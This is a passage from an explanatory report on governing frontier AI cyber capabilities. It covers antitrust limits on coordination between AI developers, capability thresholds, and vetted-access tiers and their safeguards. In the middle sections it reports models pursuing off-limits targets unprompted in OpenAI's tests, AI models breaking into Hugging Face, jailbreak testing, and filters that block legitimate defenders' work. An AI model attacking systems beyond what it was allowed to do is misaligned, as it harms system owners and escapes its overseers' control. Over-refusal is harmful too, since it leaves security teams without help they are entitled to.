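On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver to allow agreements of that second kind, so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. AI companies then approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption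 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Their request suggests they doubt that existing law allows a joint slowdown.

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Some smaller technology companies share that worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

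The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance or answer companies' questions promptly. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared a slippery slope if companies coordinated without an exemption or guidance.

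The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, but guidance would not stop private lawsuits. One lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A group that only wants to find and repair flaws does not need a waiver, and it would be wise to avoid discussing how fast AI should advance at its meetings.

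### The European Union

EU competition law applies to any agreement that affects competition in the EU, even one between two American companies. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement meets all four conditions, and prove that it does if challenged.

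A joint AI slowdown would closely resemble an agreement between carmakers that the European Commission found illegal in 2021. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Although they had not fixed prices, the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. It spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their technical cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

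The EU has no equivalent of the US antitrust exemption for threat information. Its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity encourages companies to exchange warnings, and its Digital Operational Resilience Act allows financial firms to do so, but competition law still applies. Sharing ordinary threat data should not breach that law, because the data has little commercial value to a rival.

Careless talk between competitors is legally riskier in the European Union than in the United States. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company can break the rules by revealing its future plans at a single meeting. The Commission presumes that a rival that heard the plans and stayed in the market used them, unless it clearly objected. A group with members on both sides of the Atlantic should therefore follow the European standard for what members may say in meetings.

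### Five exchanges between two AI companies

Alder and Birch are fictional companies that build competing frontier models.

1. **Alder sends Birch the internet addresses of attackers trying to steal its model. Clearly allowed.** The addresses are a threat indicator under the 2015 Act and tell Birch nothing about Alder's business. Alder must first remove any unrelated personal information.

2. **Alder describes a jailbreak that made its model write an exploit for Lintel, and the filter that now stops it. Clearly allowed under competition law.** The information is technical and protects both companies' customers. Whether the 2015 Act also applies is less certain. It covers ways of defeating a "security control", which must protect an information system or the information in it. A filter against writing exploits arguably protects everyone's systems. A filter against instructions for biological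 weapons does not, so a jailbreak that defeats only that filter probably falls outside the Act, though sharing it should still pass the rule of reason.

3. **Alder tells Birch that its unreleased model broke into a well-defended test network in eight of ten attempts. Uncertain.** The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action, and a model's ability to attack is not yet one. Alder could argue that the figure helps Birch prepare its defences. But the figure also tells Birch how far ahead Alder is and perhaps when it will launch. Alder could reduce the risk by giving the result to a government tester, or to an intermediary who tells Birch only what kind of attack to prepare for.

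4. **The two companies agree to refuse access to Cobalt, a security start-up that they suspect of reselling its access to criminals. Dangerous.** This is a boycott, which the Act does not protect, and it looks worse if Cobalt competes with either company. Alder may send Birch the technical evidence. Each company should then decide alone, under its own written rules, and record its reasons in case a court later suspects an agreement.

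5. **The two companies agree to hold back their next models until 1 March so that defenders have time to patch. Dangerous.** However sincere the motive, the agreement limits output, and the exchange of dates is future competitive planning. Informal encouragement from officials would not make it safe. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from oil companies that had propped up petrol prices. Alder can delay its own model without asking Birch, or a regulator with the legal power to do so can order both to wait.

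The third exchange is the hardest because defenders would benefit from the warning. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement that covers dangerous capabilities, but a court would still make its own judgment about a particular disclosure. A company that expects to make such disclosures regularly can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as the energy institute did. In the letter, the department states whether it currently intends to take action against a specific plan.

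### Running the group

Most of the precautions are routine and inexpensive. The group puts a narrow purpose in writing, and its members send security engineers to meetings rather than the people who set prices or plan launches. A competition lawyer approves the agenda, attends any meeting where unreleased models may come up and stops the discussion if it strays, and someone keeps minutes. Reports follow a standard form with fields for the flaw, the affected software and the fix, which leaves little room for unrelated commercial information.

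If someone mentions a launch date anyway, the others should object, leave if the talk continues, and have it recorded in the minutes. Mondaq also advises companies to keep making their own decisions and to consider whom the arrangement shuts out. A small security company that cannot get warnings about Lintel may lose customers to members that can, so the group needs admission rules it could defend to an outsider.

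A neutral intermediary can remove company names and combine results before passing them on. In the Conficker case, Georgia Tech held the sensitive data for a group of competitors. But an intermediary does not make an unlawful exchange lawful, and rivals can collude through a shared supplier. The Legal 500 reports that a US appeals court revived claims against users of shared pricing software. The court stressed allegations that the software used private data and gave common price recommendations. A provider such as Anthropic could learn about one partner's unreleased product while helping to scan the partner's code, and must not pass that information on to another partner.

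In 1998 the Justice Department approved companies sharing information about the Year 2000 computer bug, but warned them not to use this as cover for sharing prices, agreeing not to compete for particular business or refusing to deal with certain suppliers. An AI security group deserves the same suspicion if sales managers start to attend, members criticise a company for launching early, or members' release dates begin to line up without a shared security flaw to explain it. A simple check is to ask which attack an item in the minutes was meant to prevent.

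## Deciding when to restrict a model, who gets it and when access widens

Competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree on release dates or on which customers to refuse, so each developer decides alone whether a new model is dangerous enough to restrict, who may use it in the meantime, and when to widen access. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced these decisions in 2026.

### What counts as too dangerous

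Developers try to define the danger in advance with capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might become able to do, and the developer promises to add safeguards or restrict the model if that happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' thresholds. The wording varies a good deal, but most members worry about a model that enables people with little security expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and about a model that can carry out an entire attack without human help.

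| Developer | Cyber threshold as of January 2026, abridged |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond what public tools offer, in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
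| Meta (first level) | Breaks into a company network protected by best practice, from start to finish |
| Microsoft (high level) | Gives a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| OpenAI (critical level) | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severities in many hardened systems unaided, or attacks hardened targets in new ways given only a broad goal |

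A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Mythos Preview can turn a short instruction into a working exploit for an unknown flaw, so it would probably have crossed Amazon's. Meta's requires a break-in at a well-protected company, and AISI's April test did not settle whether Mythos Preview could do that.

A model can also drop below Amazon's threshold when public tools catch up, because the threshold compares the model with tools the public already has. OpenAI's critical level includes no such comparison, so a model that meets it today will keep meeting it unless "hardened" comes to mean something stronger.

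No single test can show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum recommends combining several tests and concentrating on the steps that usually slow attackers down, such as finding a zero-day, writing complex malware or extending control of a network after breaking in. It says nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough. Developers also haven't agreed on how much help to an attacker counts as "significant". Most thresholds concern novices, although highly skilled, well-funded hacking teams might do the most harm with such a model.

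Much of this is left to the developer's judgment, and the developer has a commercial interest in the decision. Restricting a model reduces sales, but it also advertises the model's power. Alex Stamos, a security expert at the start-up Corridor, dismissed Anthropic's alarming presentation of Mythos Preview as a "marketing schtick", according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. AISI's tests showed that the model's abilities were real, but they could not show that 50 organisations was the right number of users.

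### The delay of Astra

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of a threshold in use. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

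The proof came within weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when someone opened a web page. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI then rated Astra critical on 1 September and introduced it on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

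The threshold was only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the tighter controls to Astra's early results and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It kept certain larger runs for future versions on hold for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

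OpenAI ended the delay when it judged its own safeguards sufficient, not at a point set by the threshold. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other filters would have to catch the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

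Controlling who uses a model addresses only misuse by people. OpenAI also worries that a model may attack systems on its own initiative, which can happen inside the company's laboratories. It tested this by giving models extremely hard tasks and placing tempting but off-limits targets nearby. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. A provider needs that kind of evidence even if it never gives customers access to the model.

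Defenders got access to another model while Astra was held back. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to vetted users on 10 August and placed one level below critical. In testing, it responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders may find a weaker model more useful than a stronger one if the stronger one refuses their requests.

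A longer delay would raise the harder problem of what rivals do in the meantime. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing in its new policy that a developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe if others carried on without strong safeguards, Axios reported. Astra's 27-day delay was probably too short to test that argument.

### Whom to admit

A provider can select members by how widely their software is used, how well they can repair it, how secure they are themselves, where they are located and who owns them. These criteria often conflict. For example, the fictional program Lintel is widely used, but its two volunteers could not repair a hundred flaws in a month.

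Anthropic gave a lot of weight to how many people its partners' products reach. Its launch partners include some of the largest makers of operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment. When it added about 150 organisations in June, Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by reach makes sense because one repair to widely used code protects everyone who installs it. But it favours companies that already had excellent security teams. The Frontier Model Forum warns that smaller organisations may lack the staff to get through strict vetting and so lose access to useful tools.

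Many of the organisations that joined in June maintain code that others depend on, so they can repair flaws at the source. A hospital that only runs the software can report a flaw and shield its own systems, but it has to wait for the maker's patch. The June group also included healthcare, power and water organisations, which suggests that Anthropic did not strictly require members to be able to repair flaws.

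Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Every extra member is another place where an attacker might steal that access, and outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it. Vetting also has limits because, as the Forum points out, applicants can fabricate credentials, people change jobs, and a legitimate organisation may employ a dishonest insider.

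All the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among them and describes these countries as friendly to the United States. The article reposts a TechCrunch summary of Financial Times reporting.

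Chinese and Russian companies could never join Glasswing. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025, before Glasswing began, it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities in unsupported regions such as China. Mosk names Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky among the excluded companies. Kaspersky had belonged to the group that fought the Conficker worm in 2009.

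One argument for the ban is that Chinese law has, since 2021, required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to a government ministry within two days. If Huawei found the flaw in Lintel while scanning a product that contains it, the ministry would probably learn of it well before Lintel's volunteers had a patch ready. But the ban also hurts people who use Chinese products, many of whom are outside China. For example, a hospital in Spain with Lenovo computers gains nothing from a rule that stops Lenovo from searching its own code with the best available model.

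Anthropic also left independent researchers out of Glasswing at first. These researchers search other companies' software for flaws and often earn a reward for each valid report. Of about 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, Mosk attributes 52.6% to individual researchers and only 4% to the software makers' own teams. The 4% figure is too low, because he could not identify the finder for 27% and makers often don't credit their own staff. Independent researchers are harder to vet than a company and usually cannot repair what they find, but their published record of past reports is good evidence of honest intent.

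Mythos Preview had no formal application process in its first months. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic also declined to name the organisations it added in June. Some may have wanted anonymity to avoid being targeted by attackers. But without the names, a rejected company or a bank without access cannot check whether Anthropic applied its criteria evenly. Publishing the criteria and the number of applicants refused under each would help without naming anyone.

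### An earlier inner circle: Spectre and Meltdown

Large technology companies have shared dangerous knowledge within a small group before. In June 2017 a Google researcher told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. The flaws let a malicious program use traces left by this guesswork to read data belonging to other programs. On a shared cloud server, one customer might have been able to read another's passwords.

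The companies planned to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. They brought in the main makers of operating systems and the largest cloud companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, whose fixes would protect the most people. The secrecy gave them about seven months to work on a problem that affected most of the world's computers. Nobody has shown that attackers used the flaws during that time.

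The secret came out six days early, after outsiders noticed Linux developers rushing through a large, unexplained change to the system's code, which they had to make in public. Smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws at the same time as everybody else, and several set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. Developers of the operating system FreeBSD had heard only in late December, and the US government's cyber emergency team learned from public reports. Intel later told Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws.

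According to the Wall Street Journal, however, Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel apparently cared more about these companies' great reach than about where they were based, while Anthropic gave priority to where companies were based.

Even after a small group had seven months to prepare repairs, one of Intel's updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and in late January 2018 the company told customers to stop installing it. A larger group of testers might have caught the problem, but it might also have leaked the vulnerabilities sooner.

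The precedent supports telling the largest companies first, with two reservations. Smaller companies that run the same systems need some warning before the public announcement, even if only a few days. Also, the 2017 embargo had an end date, after which everyone would have the same information, whereas a company outside Glasswing was waiting for access to a tool and nobody had told it when to expect it.

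### From 50 organisations to open applications

In April Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs of models like it. About 50 organisations had access then, and about 200 had it after 2 June. In its June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, Glasswing reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

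Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, alongside the restricted Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with different safeguards. When filters on Fable 5 detect a high-risk cybersecurity request, they block it, and in most cases the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic apparently settled for strong but imprecise safeguards. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters might divert some legitimate security work.

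Before the June release, an attacker who wanted this level of hacking skill had to steal access from Anthropic or a member. After it, anyone could reach the underlying model, and only the filters prevented attackers from using its hacking skills. A reliable jailbreak could have ended the defenders' head start overnight, however carefully Anthropic had chosen the members. A US government order interrupted access to both models later in June.

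In August, Anthropic tried another way of widening access, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a separate product, Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. They could not give the model their own instructions, such as a request for an exploit. Security companies began building similar products.

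This is a sensible compromise, because most defenders want a patch and don't need to talk to the model. It has an obvious weakness, because the product is meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code such as Lintel's and upload it. A detailed list of the code's flaws would help an attacker, so Anthropic still has to check who is scanning what.

On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with open applications. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for more sensitive work. Maintainers, smaller security companies and independent researchers with a record of reporting flaws can now apply for the lowest tier, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Glasswing's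 members went straight to the highest tier, for which Anthropic and the US government jointly vet organisations, as CNA reported.

The price has fallen as well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the November model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost Glasswing members once their credits ran out. The lower price may matter as much to a small organisation as a place on the access list.

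In the 2026 announcements, wider access depended mainly on better safeguards, but there was no test for when safeguards would be good enough, so an excluded company could not tell whether it would wait a month or a year. A provider could instead use Amazon's comparison with public tools and commit in advance to widening access when, for example, a freely available model reaches 80% of the restricted model's score on an agreed test. By then, attackers would gain little from getting into the programme.

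### How long the lead lasts

Restricting a model buys time only while attackers have nothing comparable. ExploitBench, a test used by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives an idea of the gap. It asks models to build working exploits for software flaws and reports the share of attack goals they achieve. Mosk collects these scores:

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score |
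|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 21.4 |

Mythos Preview scored well over twice as high as GLM-5.2, which came out ten weeks after Glasswing's launch, and led GPT-5.5 by a smaller margin. On another test, which used 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

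The lead over American rivals disappeared within five months. By 1 September Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it tested Astra on 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic had forecast in June that many other companies would have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI had one within three months. OpenAI has argued that such abilities are unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

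Chinese models matter more for this purpose, because attackers can run some of them without anyone's permission. AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind, which would put a Chinese equal of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was further ahead of earlier models than the usual trend predicts. Still, a defender in December 2026 should plan as if the lead from Mythos Preview has run out. Any remaining lead comes from newer models such as Mythos 5.2, so a provider has to decide whether to restrict each new generation.

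The security company Aisle doubted that there had ever been much of a lead. In April it gave small, cheap open-weight models the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models it tried, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted one of the best-known flaws. American Banker quotes Aisle's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, as concluding that the real advantage in AI security "is the system, not the model", by which he means the software around the model that chooses what to examine and checks the answers.

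The main reply is that Aisle's models had a lot of help. Anthropic had already found the flaws, so nobody had to search millions of lines of code for the right place. Judging whether 40 lines of Lintel contain a mistake is much easier than finding one in the whole program. Testing on code known to be faulty also can't reveal false alarms, so a model that called all code faulty would have passed. Spotting a flaw is also easier than building an exploit, the skill ExploitBench measures.

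An experiment on a different small model shows how much such help can matter. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine flaws in a program and had a model with 1.2 billion parameters look for them. They gave it software that recognised suspicious patterns, a hand-made collection of exploits, and a tool that confirmed when an exploit had caused a memory error. This system found all nine flaws. Without the hand-made parts, the model could not trigger any of them, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two. The system's success depended almost entirely on the supporting software, which was built by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect.

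Fort's argument is stronger when the system is large and the flaws are new. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a program that automatically improves the software around a model. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. It ran for a week on 192 graphics processors. A government or a rich criminal group could afford that, so keeping Mythos Preview private probably gave defenders little protection against them. The restriction would have done more to hold back attackers who lacked the money or skill to build such a system.

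### Narrow or broad access: a worked example

Suppose a provider expects attackers to have an equally good model in six months. It can admit 13 large organisations or 200 organisations of all sizes. Mosk estimates that Glasswing's launch partners and IBM, 13 organisations in all, each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than they would have without access. Makers usually publish a flaw together with a patch, so this example counts each disclosed flaw as repaired. Suppose also that the other 187 organisations would each find 6 extra flaws a month, a figure chosen only for illustration.

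| Who has access | Extra repairs per month | Length of lead | Repairs before attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 large organisations | 468 | 6 months | 2,808 |
| 200 organisations | 1,590 | 6 months | 9,540 |
| 200, but the smaller ones repair only 1 flaw a month | 655 | 6 months | 3,930 |
| The same 200, and the model leaks after 3 months | 655 | 3 months | 1,965 |
| 13 for two months, then 200 that repair everything | 468, then 1,590 | 6 months | 7,296 |

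If everyone repairs the flaws they find, broad access is much better than narrow access, and it would still be better if a leak ended the lead after only two months. If the smaller organisations can repair only one flaw in six, the result is much closer, and broad access has to stay secure for more than four months to beat narrow access. It also leaves 935 known flaws unrepaired every month, and an attacker could learn of any of them by stealing somebody's files.

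The last row resembles Anthropic's decision to widen access after about two months. This delay results in 2,244 fewer repairs than admitting all 200 at once. It could be worthwhile if the provider uses the two months to test its security checks and find people who can help the smaller members with repairs, but not if the newcomers were ready on the first day.

The totals treat all flaws alike, which favours broad access. A flaw in Windows or Linux can expose far more people than one in a water company's billing software, and many of the flaws would never have attracted an attacker. The example also leaves out the time it takes to install a patch after its release. An organisation that takes 43 days, the median in 2025, would be protected in time only by patches released in roughly the first four and a half months.

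## Setting and enforcing the terms of use

Each defender a provider admits adds an account that someone could steal or misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI manage this risk by sorting applicants into tiers. In higher tiers, the model refuses fewer requests, but applicants have to prove more and accept stricter login rules.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Project Glasswing in October, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that flaws are real. Red Team Access adds exploit writing and penetration testing, in which specialists (a "red team") attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for testing systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. OpenAI's Daybreak has a defensive tier, Blue, and an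 offensive tier, Red.

The table compares their rules in early December 2026, using Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the Daybreak guide published by OpenAI.

| | Anthropic Defense | Anthropic Red Team | Anthropic Specialized | OpenAI Blue | OpenAI Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations | Organisations and adult individuals | Organisations |
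| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 | None published | None published |
| Login | Two or more proofs of identity; must resist phishing from 15 December | Must resist phishing | Must resist phishing, with single sign-on | Physical security key for individuals; separate rules for organisations | Separate rules for organisations |
| API keys | Replaced every 7 days; banned from 15 December | Replaced every 7 days or turned off | Replaced every 7 days or turned off | No expiry rule published | No expiry rule published; GPT-6 Cyber also needs approved network addresses |
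| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Zero retention needs separate approval | Zero retention needs separate approval |
| Target review time | 2 days | 2 weeks, currently longer | None set | None published | None published |
| Work for clients | Separate approval | Separate approval | Separate approval | Only through a partner programme | Only through a partner programme |
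| US government review | None stated | None stated | Every new applicant | None stated | None stated |

### Proving identity and security work

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. The verification company Persona runs these checks, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The checks should catch an invented company, but criminals can register a real one, so the higher tiers also require proof of security work.

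Applicants for Defense Access only need to describe their work, but a company's own red team must provide much more to get Red Team Access. It must document the company's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

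A testing firm can qualify with one item from a short list, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the CVE catalogue. The credit looks too easy to get, because a criminal group's front company could earn one by reporting a minor flaw in an obscure program, and AI has made such flaws easy to find. Small firms without any of the listed items face a stricter test, including at least a year of business registration and two certified testers. Anthropic could sensibly require every firm to have been registered for at least a year, though it does reserve the right to refuse applicants who meet the listed conditions.

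Anthropic may also turn away a genuine security company because of its customers or its location. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists concerns about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about organisations that could be forced to hand over their access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each new applicant with the US government. It does not explain in that document what officials check or whether they can veto an applicant.

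Microsoft's experience shows why it matters that governments can compel members to hand over what they learn. Since 2008, its Active Protections Program has given security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so they can prepare to detect attacks. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before the first patches. Microsoft investigated whether the details had leaked from the programme, but nobody has publicly proved that they did. Bloomberg reported in August that Microsoft had stopped sending sample exploit code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government.

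An identity check would not have prevented a leak of this kind, because the members were real security companies. A provider also has to consider which laws a member must obey, and give that member no more than its work requires. Providers of AI models can switch off a member's access, whereas Microsoft cannot recall a warning it has sent. The member would still know about any flaws it had already found.

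### Securing the account

An attacker can still steal a vetted company's login. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers and did not use the model for hacking. If so, stricter vetting of Glasswing's members would not have kept them out, and a filter for dangerous requests would not have detected them. The rules need to cover the provider's own contractors, and someone has to monitor accounts for unusual behavior, even when each request is harmless.

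The login rules are meant to make stolen credentials less useful. A program normally connects to a model with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who copies it. If keys expire every seven days, a thief can use a stolen one for a week at most. *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes Anthropic's preferred alternative, which replaces permanent keys with short-lived credentials tied to the customer's own identity system. Defense Access customers must switch by 15 December 2026.

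Applicants for the two upper tiers must declare that they replace keys at least every seven days, but the setup guide requires them to turn keys off altogether. A team that turns keys off satisfies both requirements.

Both upper tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Applicants only attest to these, so Anthropic is relying on their word unless it checks later. Anthropic can enforce the user limits itself. If a Red Team customer has more than 75 users, or a Specialized customer more than 25, including administrators, the whole organisation loses its special access until the number comes down. The caps reduce the number of logins an attacker could steal, but they do little to limit the damage from a single theft, because one login can run many AI agents at once.

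OpenAI is stricter with individuals. They need a physical security key, and OpenAI's account protection disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message, so an attacker could not get in by using a convincing fake login page. However, someone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may never get the account back, which could be a hardship for a volunteer maintainer.

### What each tier permits

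A separate filter may block a request to a model, or the model may refuse it because of its training. OpenAI's Blue tier removes the filter on some models but leaves the trained refusals. In the August test, OpenAI found that Blue raised the share of requests for advanced work that GPT-5.6 Sol completed only from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Red, completed 95%. The requests included combining exploits and getting around a login. A team approved for Blue should therefore expect almost no help with offensive testing. The figures don't show how well Blue works for the defensive jobs it is meant for.

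OpenAI also doesn't reduce refusals for Blue customers on its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic instead offers Mythos 5.2 in every tier and varies what the model will do in each. Some security researchers say Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

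OpenAI added a further level of approval on 5 November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and Astra critical. Each organisation in Daybreak Red needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers, after which the extra approval may exclude few people.

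Anthropic has published a more direct comparison of its tiers. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times under each tier's safeguards. Help Net Security reported the results:

| Access | Trials | Blocked at some point | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
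| None | 50 | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 50 | 0 | 34 |

With no safeguards, which is how Anthropic represents Specialized Access, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The two upper tiers differ in which actions they block, such as deploying ransomware or tampering with high-risk safety systems, but the benchmark apparently didn't test those actions. For the operations it did test, the filters provide no protection against a dishonest Red Team customer, so Anthropic has to rely on vetting and monitoring.

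The model succeeded 34 times on the benchmark under Red Team Access, and the safeguards in Defense Access prevented 30 of those successes. Most of this reduction is deliberate, because the benchmark consists of attacks and the tier is for defence. But the safeguards also restrict legitimate users who need to carry out attacks. Independent penetration testers cannot get more than Defense Access, because the higher tiers are only for organisations. A testing firm gets Defense Access while it waits for its Red Team review, so the model will block most of its core work for weeks.

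The benchmark cannot show how often the filters wrongly stop a hospital's security team from analysing malicious software. To measure this, Anthropic would have to test its tiers on ordinary defensive tasks and publish the share blocked by mistake. Such mistakes do happen. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms.

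Four successes in 50 trials under Defense Access may also be too many. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds could be quite different, because the sample is small and all four successes may have come from one or two easy challenges. But an attacker with a stolen Defense account can keep trying, so Anthropic needs to notice repeated blocks and suspend the account before an attempt succeeds.

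The zero in the first row matters most in an emergency. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards prevented Hugging Face's responders from using frontier models during the incident, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Even Anthropic's two-day review is too slow for someone whose network is under attack. Security teams should apply before they need access, and providers should offer an emergency route for victims they can identify.

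### Keeping the model within bounds

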